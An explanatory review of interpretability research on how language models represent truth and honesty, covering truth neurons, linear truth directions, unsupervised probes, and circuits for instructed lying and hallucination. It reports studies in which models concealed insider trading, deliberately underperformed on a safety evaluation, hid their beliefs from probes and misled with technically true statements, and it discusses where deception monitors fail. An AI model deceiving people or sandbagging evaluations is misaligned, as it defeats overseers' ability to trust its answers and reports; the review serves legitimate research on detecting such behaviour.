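A neuron that adds 0.02 to the probability of the right letter and subtracts 0.01 from that of the wrong letter scores 0.03. Li and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly, and kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of them. They counted units in the attention part of each layer as neurons, as well as units in the MLPs.

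If none of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had anything to do with truth, about 23,000 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probing can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found "emotional" regions in a dead salmon, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, and they selected the neurons on one half of the questions and tested them on the other.

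Researchers found between 35 and 655 truth neurons in each of six models. Setting 37 of them to zero in Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while setting 37 random neurons to zero left it at 62.1%. Accuracy fell in the other five models too, and the truth neurons also affected performance on other tests of knowledge.

This effect is much larger than the one Cavus and colleagues found for H-Neurons, but it may not be an effect on truthfulness. With two options, a model that can no longer do the task scores about 50%. Four of the six models ended up within one point of that, which would also happen if the neurons helped a model compare two options or match an answer to its letter. One of the four, the smaller OLMo 2, had started at 50.8%, so it was already near chance before the intervention on its 655 truth neurons. Only Llama 3.1 8B fell clearly below 50%, as it would if it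 had started choosing false answers more often than true ones, but it might also have stopped naming an option on some questions.

The random control doesn't rule this out. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a model's activations on any given token matter little to its output, so a randomly chosen neuron usually has little effect, whereas Li and colleagues selected neurons with large effects on the answer. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are just as influential on other multiple-choice questions, such as which of two words is longer, but have no known connection with truth.

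Neurons used as detectors have a similar problem more widely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen from their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier. They could also steer behaviour. A neuron can be useful in these ways without responding to only one thing.

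To test whether a truth neuron is involved in honesty, researchers would have to switch it off and then ask the model about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once after giving it a reason to mislead. If both answers become wrong, the model has probably lost some knowledge or the ability to express it. If only the second answer changes, the neuron is involved in honesty.

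## The view that honesty is one direction

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, even randomly chosen neurons detected wrong answers better than chance, so it makes sense to read all of a model's activations together. Researchers who do this look for one direction that separates true statements from false ones on any topic.

On this view, truth has a distributed code but also a location, as in the rotated four-neuron code. Each coordinate of the residual stream might contribute a little to the truth direction, but the direction is still one specific line. It resembles the face axes that Chang and Tsao found in monkey cortex, except that it doesn't belong to a single cell, as each of those axes did.

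Most of the evidence is about truth, not honesty. The earliest experiments varied neither what a model believed nor what it asserted.

### Subtracting one average from another

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the activations these statements produced in Llama 2 models of three sizes. To choose which activations to study, they prompted a model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including those at the full stop, strongly affected the label. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores its classification of the whole statement there.

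To find the direction, they averaged the activations for true statements (μ₊) and for false ones (μ₋) and subtracted:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The probe uses θ as its weights, so a new activation x gets the score θ · x. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this difference of means began as a steering method, and Marks and Tegmark turned it into a classifier.

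Here is an example with invented activations that have only two coordinates.

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | (4, 2), (3, −1), (1, 1), (0, −2) | (2, 0) |
| False statements | (0, 2), (−1, −1), (−3, 1), (−4, −2) | (−2, 0) |

The difference of means is θ = (4, 0). The true statements score 16, 12, 4 and 0, and the false ones score 0, −4, −12 and −16, so one true statement and one false statement tie at 0. They tie because the activations also vary along a diagonal for some reason unrelated to truth, such as topic, and this variation affects the first coordinate.

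Marks and Tegmark correct for this by multiplying θ by the inverse of Σ, the matrix that describes how activations vary around their group's average:

```
Σ = | 2.5  1.5 |        Σ⁻¹θ = (2.5, -1.5)
    | 1.5  2.5 |
```

The true statements now score 7, 9, 1 and 3, and the false ones score −3, −1, −9 and −7. A threshold of zero separates the two groups perfectly.

The corrected direction is better for reading truth, but the uncorrected one is better for changing it. Adding (4, 0) to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. Reaching the same score with the corrected direction means adding about (2.94, −1.76), which moves the activation to (0.94, −1.76). That is only about three-quarters of the way to the true average along the first axis, and well off to one side. Logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, tends towards the corrected direction given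 plenty of data.

This may explain a result from Marks and Tegmark. They used statements about cities and their negations to find directions, then shifted the models' activations along those directions while the models labelled Spanish translations as true or false. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85, and 0.97 in the reverse experiment, which shifted true statements towards "FALSE". The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as accurately.

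However, part of the causal effect may come from how expected a word is rather than from truth. Marks and Tegmark made another direction from ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it had nothing to do with truth. Among the Spanish translations, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95.

Probability explains much less well why the probes can read truth. "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the statement false, and probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements. Wording doesn't explain it either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of city statements and their negations, then tested them on negated Spanish translations. They scored 50%, while Marks and Tegmark's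 probes had scored 96% and 99% in the two larger models.

### Finding a direction without labels

People have to know the answers already to label statements as true or false, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows that people do not. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by using contrast-consistent search (CCS).

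They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and answered it both ways, which gives one text ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and another ending in "No" (x⁻). One of the two must be true and the other false. The activations also differ because the last word differs, so they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe, whose output p is meant to be the probability that a text is true, to minimize the sum of two terms:

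consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes that.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

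Neither term includes the right answer. CCS needs no truth labels because it relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values, whether or not the experimenter knows which is true. The first two rows have the same total, which shows a limitation of the method. CCS can find a line but does not identify which end of it is "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways round and kept the better result, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%.

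Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A more interesting test for honesty put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA did not fall. It was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. At least in that model, the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong.

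But any feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair also makes the loss zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes the most prominent difference left after removing the difference in wording is the model's knowledge, but it might be something else.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that this worry was justified and that probes trained with labels have a similar problem. They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using true and false statements on several topics. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic they had not seen in training, but 37–41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

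A probe with no information about truth would score 50%, so these probes had some information but reversed true and false. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%.

CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% even though its loss was close to zero. At one layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.99 and statements with "not" an average of 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average makes this difficult for a linear probe, because the two groups then have the same average score along any direction. But the probes behind these figures were small nonlinear networks, which can still separate groups that have the same average. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the general idea of CCS than against the claim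 that one direction carries truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection would apply even if probes handled negation correctly. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe could extract truths from a model without identifying its beliefs.

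They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The first two conditions correspond roughly to prediction and causal effect. The third matters because beliefs can be false. If a direction always matched the facts, even when the model was mistaken, it would not be tracking the model's beliefs.

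Levinstein and Herrmann also list properties that a probe could easily detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Marks and Tegmark partly answer the question of use with their interventions, but they acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### A second direction for negated statements

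The failure on "not" has an elegant explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth affects activations along two directions. The general direction, t_G, depends only on whether a statement is true. The other, t_P, depends on truth combined with polarity, which means whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Let τ be +1 for true and −1 for false, and let p be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Then, for statements on one topic, the activation is approximately

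a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the topic's average. For affirmative statements p = 1, so truth moves the activation along t_G + t_P. For negated ones it moves along t_G − t_P.

If someone trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements alone, it will point along t_G + t_P. Its score on a negated statement, apart from a constant, will be proportional to

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

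If the direction t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it does no better than guessing on those statements, and if t_P is longer, it labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

For example, let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score from affirmative probe (1, 2) | Score from t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
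| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Averaging over all four statements cancels t_P, because t_P adds as much to one true statement as it subtracts from the other. A difference of means over a balanced mixture therefore recovers t_G, and that one direction is enough to classify all four statements.

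In the table, t_P is positive for both statements that mention Paris and France and negative for both that mention Paris and Japan, so it might represent whether the city and country go together, ignoring "not". Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a "close association" feature could mislead probes like this. Something similar can happen without negation. *How High Is 0.6?* cites their result that a probe from the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on "x is larger than y", scored 7% on "x is smaller than y". The larger model's probe scored 55%.

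Bürger and colleagues built a detector from this model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as fitting one direction to truth and another to polarity, then combining a statement's scores on the two. Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. On more complex cases, in which the language model itself produced the lies, it reports 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. When a reader asked whether t_G was a basic feature or a mixture of others, Bürger replied that they could not rule out a mixture.

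Newer work suggests that the two directions describe a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes for affirmative city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became the stronger of the two, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

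The formula predicts this as t_G becomes longer than t_P. A natural interpretation is that the model first represents the association between Paris and France, then combines it with "not" to determine whether the statement is true. Larger models may combine the two more fully. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction become more consistent as models become more capable.

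The negation problem is therefore no longer a strong objection to a single truth direction for simple facts in later layers. The evidence for a single direction is weaker for harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have a more stable direction.

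### Why training might produce a linear code

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they do so because true statements tend to cluster together in text, as do false ones. If a page has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model can predict the next sentence better by assigning a higher probability to another falsehood.

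They tested this idea in a very small transformer. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict the last word better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

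H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

Knowing whether an example is true provides 1 bit of information if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even with 99% true examples, the model learned to separate true from false linearly. It memorized the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of the mechanism, suppose the model has memorized that France goes with Paris. The contributions of the two words cancel for the input "France, Paris", but for "France, Rome" they leave a remainder, say of length 2. This remainder points in a different direction for each mistake, so it cannot itself be a general truth direction.

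But a transformer rescales its activations to a standard length, here 1. If every activation also has a fixed component of length 1, at right angles to any remainder, that component stays at 1 for the true pair, which has no remainder. It shrinks to 1/√(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45 for the false pair, whose remainder has length 2, so the fixed component becomes a truth direction. In the trained model, too, a linear probe could separate true from false only after this rescaling.

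The evidence that real text has the required pattern is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues studied news articles with labeled events and found that two "certainly false" events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. However, these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event but no false statement, so the pattern may arise partly because denials tend to appear together.

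Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which behaved as the hypothesis predicts. It assigned the correct answer in the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. They describe their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

In the small model, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most of the training text repeated a misconception, the direction would mark the misconception as true. This would make it a flawed truth detector but closer to what researchers need to study honesty, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes.

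### From false statements to deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for deception directly. They trained linear probes by logistic regression on two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

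The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. This is the strongest evidence so far that a direction tracks dishonesty and not just falsehood, because the training and test settings were so different.

Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 non-deceptive responses, so only about 9% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

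The 1% figure also comes from chat unrelated to deception. A probe that responded to the *topic* of deception would rarely flag such chat, but it might flag an honest employee's question about insider trading rules. A fairer threshold would come from honest responses in situations where lying was tempting.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes were much less accurate on models trained to conceal their beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

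### Fifty examples of correct answers

Researchers have also used a difference of means to choose answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took fifty multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one:

d = h(question, correct answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer).

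They averaged d over the fifty questions and rescaled the average to length 1 to get a direction δ. For a new question, they computed δ · h for each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest value. They did not change the model or use it to generate text.

The results depended heavily on the comparison used to find the direction. Subtracting the activation for a question with no answer gave a direction that mostly indicated that an answer was present. In Gemma 2 2B, using this direction to pick answers gave the correct one for only 27.6% of school science questions, compared with 66.5% for the direction based on wrong answers. Picking the answer with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length, was correct 44.4% of the time.

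Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat this probability baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on the science questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. But when the method judged one model's answers to the science questions one at a time, its AUROC was only 0.693. When a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, using the direction to choose one gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the 36.0% from the model's default answer. A perfect choice would have given 46.7%.

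Armstrong and colleagues interpret the direction in the TruthfulQA result as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, although this result looks the most relevant to honesty. Such answers can differ in tone as well as truth. Classifiers given only the wording, like those in *How High Is 0.6?*, would help show how much of the gain depends on style.

Even a perfect correctness direction would not be an honesty direction, because a mistaken answer can still be honest. The experimenters also supplied the answers and the labels, and the models had no reason to mislead anyone. When a model is told to answer incorrectly and says that Paris is in Egypt, Marks and Tegmark count this as compliance, which they exclude from their study of truth along with deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that models also deceived people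 with statements that were misleading but not false.

A direction could still help detect lies if it represented belief rather than honesty. If it reliably showed whether the model believed a statement, a monitor could compare that reading with what the model asserted and flag any sincere-sounding assertion that the model represented as false. The monitor would still need a way to recognize fiction and role-play, and it would miss Berger's misleading truths.

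Armstrong and colleagues also report evidence against a single direction even for correctness. They measured the cosines between the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. A cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.31. Azizian (2025) had already reported the same pattern in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. The science direction helped with most other factual questions, but on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a passage, its accuracy was 11 to 27 points below the probability baseline.

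Tasks can still share a direction when the cosine between their individual directions is low. Suppose each task's direction is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a task-specific part of length 3, with all the parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between two tasks is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although both contain the same common part. Bürger and colleagues' model has this structure, with t_G shared between affirmative and negated statements. The low cosines suggest, though, that any general correctness signal in these models is small compared with the signals specific to each task.

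## The view that honesty is spread over many mechanisms

If a model's general signal for correctness is as weak as those low cosines suggest, honesty may have no single location. The best argument for this view is based on what a model has to do to answer honestly, so it requires no measurements.

### Four steps to an honest answer

Suppose someone asks a model when a minor basketball player was born. To answer honestly, the model has to retrieve what it has learned about the player, detect whether that includes the date, account for what the user wants, and produce words that match. Any of these steps can fail while the others work.

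| Step | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a belief | The model learned the wrong date | Honest mistake |
| Notice whether it knows | It has no date, but the name is familiar | Made-up date |
| Weigh what the user wants | It knows the date, but the user insists on another | Flattery or a lie |
| Produce matching words | It knows the date but a likelier-sounding number wins | Slip |

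A neural network need not have a single variable for honesty, just as a car has no single part that makes it reliable. The car can fail to start because of a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter motor.

This shows only that honesty need not have a single mechanism. The first failure in the table isn't dishonest, and one signal might still control the third step. If a single direction determined whether the model says what it believes, we could reasonably call it an honesty direction, even if falsehoods also had other causes.

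The steps matter for interpreting experiments. If a model says it has picked a number in a guessing game but never settled on one, its later inconsistent answers may look like lies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates an earlier commitment from a later report of it, and a model's preference from its output. In guessing-game and stock-trading experiments, deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

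### Could one signal count as a belief?

The first step requires something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for it, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite readings.
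- Uniformity: the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

A single located signal could in principle meet all four standards. The general truth direction does fairly well on accuracy and on negation, which is part of coherence. Marks and Tegmark's interventions offer some evidence of use. Uniformity is the hardest standard for the directions found so far to meet, because a signal that works for statements about cities but not for arithmetic fails it.

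A collection of task-specific signals also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, however accurate each signal is, because interpreting them takes a different decoder for each subject. This is awkward for the many-mechanisms view, because the more scattered a model's signals for truth are, the less it has beliefs by this standard, and the less sense it makes to ask whether it states them honestly. But Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to the people interpreting it, and a model could have beliefs that are inconvenient for people to read.

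None of the four standards covers what the model asserts, so a signal that met them all would complete only the first of the four steps.

### Copying an honest run into a lying one

To find which parts matter in the later steps, researchers often use activation patching, the method behind Marks and Tegmark's swap of Toronto for Chicago. For lying, it works like this:

1. Give the model a statement with an instruction to be honest, and store its activations.
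2. Give it the same statement with an instruction to lie, and record the answer.
3. Repeat the lying run, but overwrite the activations of one part with those stored from the honest run.
4. Let the later layers continue as usual, and see whether the answer changes.

A convenient score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched accuracy − lying accuracy) / (honest accuracy − lying accuracy).

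It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores honest performance.

Backup parts can make this score misleading. Suppose two heads both carry the instruction to lie, and either is enough to produce the lie. Patching activations from an honest run into one head leaves the lie intact, so each head looks irrelevant when tested alone. But copying either head's activations from the lying run into an honest run does produce the lie.

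Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, applied the method to Llama 2 70B, an older chat model. They used true-or-false statements so easy that a much smaller model got them right with over 85% confidence. With suitable prompts, the large model scored above 95% when told to be honest and below 5% when told to lie. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have used information about the right answers when told to lie.

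They first trained probes for truth on individual attention heads. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes on lying runs fell as low as 10%, so they labeled most true statements false and most false statements true. We would expect this if the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then flips the result.

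Patching also implicated layers 19 to 23. Replacing the outputs of all attention heads in those layers raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Campbell and colleagues then left heads out of the patch one at a time and found 46 whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%.

More heads may be involved than the search found. The search used 50 statements, so accuracy could change only in steps of two percentage points. A head that made every honest answer slightly more likely, without changing any of the 50 answers, would count as having no effect.

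The patch also worked much better for some instructions than for others. These are the results for scientific facts, on which the honest run scored 96.2%:

| Instruction | Lying run | After patching 46 heads | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be deceitful and always answer wrongly (used to choose the heads) | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 8.2% | 88.7% | 91% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 2.5% | 88.1% | 91% |
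| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 2.5% | 78.0% | 81% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner | 2.5% | 44.0% | 44% |

The last instruction produces the same wrong answers as the others, but the patch closes less than half the gap, and only 28% of it for statements about companies. Perhaps the 46 heads respond partly to talk of lying and deceit, and a plain request for inaccuracy works through a different mechanism. If so, even instructed lies about simple facts involve more than one mechanism.

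What the heads carry is also unclear. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the flip might reflect truth, intent or something more general, such as the choice of answer word. Patching in activations from an honest run on a *different* statement could separate intent from the answer. Suppose the lying model is given a true statement, and the patch comes from an honest run on a false one. The model should now answer "True" if the heads carry the intention to be honest, and "False" if they carry the answer.

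### Following one lie through a model

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, broke an instructed lie into stages. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations partway through the network to give a rough idea of which word it would produce if it stopped there. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra". At one of the markers that the chat format inserts before the reply, the lens showed a mixture of wrong cities, including Sydney and Perth. The model answered "Melbourne".

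They then set the outputs of different parts to zero, averaging over 200 prompts. The results suggest the following order:

- Around layer 10, the markers before the reply take in the subject, such as "Australia".
- In layers 11 and 12, they take in the words that ask for a lie.
- MLPs in layers 1 to 15 help to form the lie at these markers.
- Around layer 13, the last token before the reply reads the result.

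Disrupting these stages made the model worse at lying, and without the MLPs it often told the truth. Huan and colleagues repeated the interventions on requests for true answers and saw little effect. They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5 7B, in somewhat later layers.

To find the most important attention heads, researchers picked the one whose removal reduced lying most, then the one whose removal along with the first reduced it most, and so on. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads brought lying down to the model's ordinary error rate on questions it usually answered correctly.

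Removing the heads that read the word "lie" may only keep the model from processing the instruction to lie. A person who tells the truth because he didn't hear a request to lie hasn't become more honest. Huan and colleagues report that removing the heads also reduces deception in longer conversations, but evidence about lies the model wasn't asked to tell would be more informative.

They also found separate directions for white versus malicious lies and for stating a falsehood versus leaving something out. These directions are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms of dishonesty. A white lie about a burnt cake is kinder than a malicious lie, so the direction between them may represent only kindness.

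### How a half-recognised name leads to a false answer

A model can say something false without being told to lie, if it fails to notice that it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signals of this in two Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

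They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the end of each name into features. For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. They calculated this score separately for the four kinds of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favored a feature that worked for all four kinds over one that recognized only films. They found a feature for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. It fired for the invented player Wilson Brown and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

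Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller model decline almost every question about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues also found that these features affect the attention heads that fetch facts about a name. Those heads attend less to the name when the unknown-name feature is stronger.

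Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features, mapped how these influenced one another, and tested the results by intervening in the original model. Features for "can't answer" appear to be on by default whenever a user asks something. Features for known names and known answers suppress them.

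A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Let k be the strength of the known-name signal, from 0 to 1, and let the "can't answer" signal be

r = 1 − k.

Suppose the model declines to answer when r is above 0.5.

| Question | k | r | Does the model know the answer? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | 1 | 0 | Yes | Says basketball |
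| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | 0 | 1 | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | Names a paper by other people |

The name of Karpathy, an AI researcher, is familiar enough to turn off the refusal, but that familiarity doesn't supply the title of a paper he wrote. The model still produces an answer, and the most likely one is a well-known paper in his field. The real model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the known-name and known-answer features, the model eventually declined to answer, as it would in the table if k fell to 0.3.

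This explains the error without any intention to mislead, because the failure lies in the second step and not in the third.

The circuit explains only part of the model's behavior. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

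Even noticing ignorance seems to involve more than one signal. Besides the features for recognizing a name, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate one for being unsure of an answer. It was active just before the reply and distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on phrases such as "remains under investigation" in a sentence about the cause of a fire.

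### Different tasks, different directions

Geometric evidence also suggests that there are many signals, though this evidence is about whether answers are correct, not whether they are honest. Azizian trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian calls near-orthogonal. But the probes for the two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and each worked well on the other set.

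"Near-orthogonal" is a generous term for a cosine of 0.5, which means an angle of 60 degrees. The main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a strong resemblance. Armstrong and colleagues measured cosines that fit the term better. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the three pairs of tasks had a cosine above 0.10.

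Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the same task would also help interpret these cosines. If training noise kept even the cosine between those two probes down to 0.6, a value of 0.5 between probes for different tasks would be weak evidence that the tasks use different signals.

Azizian also trained sparse probes and found that, for most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the L1 penalty selects somewhat arbitrarily among correlated inputs, as it did with the H-Neurons.

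The transfer tests are better evidence. Probes trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. So did the best weighted combination of the six tasks' own directions, even though Azizian chose the weights using the seventh task. The six directions together therefore still lacked much of what the seventh task needed. (A later section takes up how tasks can have different directions and still share one.)

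In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with ten datasets and four models. Their probes read the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. In one Mistral model, this gave an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia, compared with 0.71 at the last token. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but rarely better than a simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer words. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. The test was lenient, because Orgad and colleagues counted even a reversed signal as successful transfer.

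Their most useful result for the four steps comes from asking the model each trivia question 30 times. They trained separate probes to recognize different patterns of answers. The probes for questions that produced more than ten different answers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, while those for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time reached only 0.59 to 0.67. Such repeated wrong answers are probably settled misconceptions, which may look much like knowledge inside the network. Much of the success of "truth" probes may therefore come from detecting uncertainty, which belongs to the second step.

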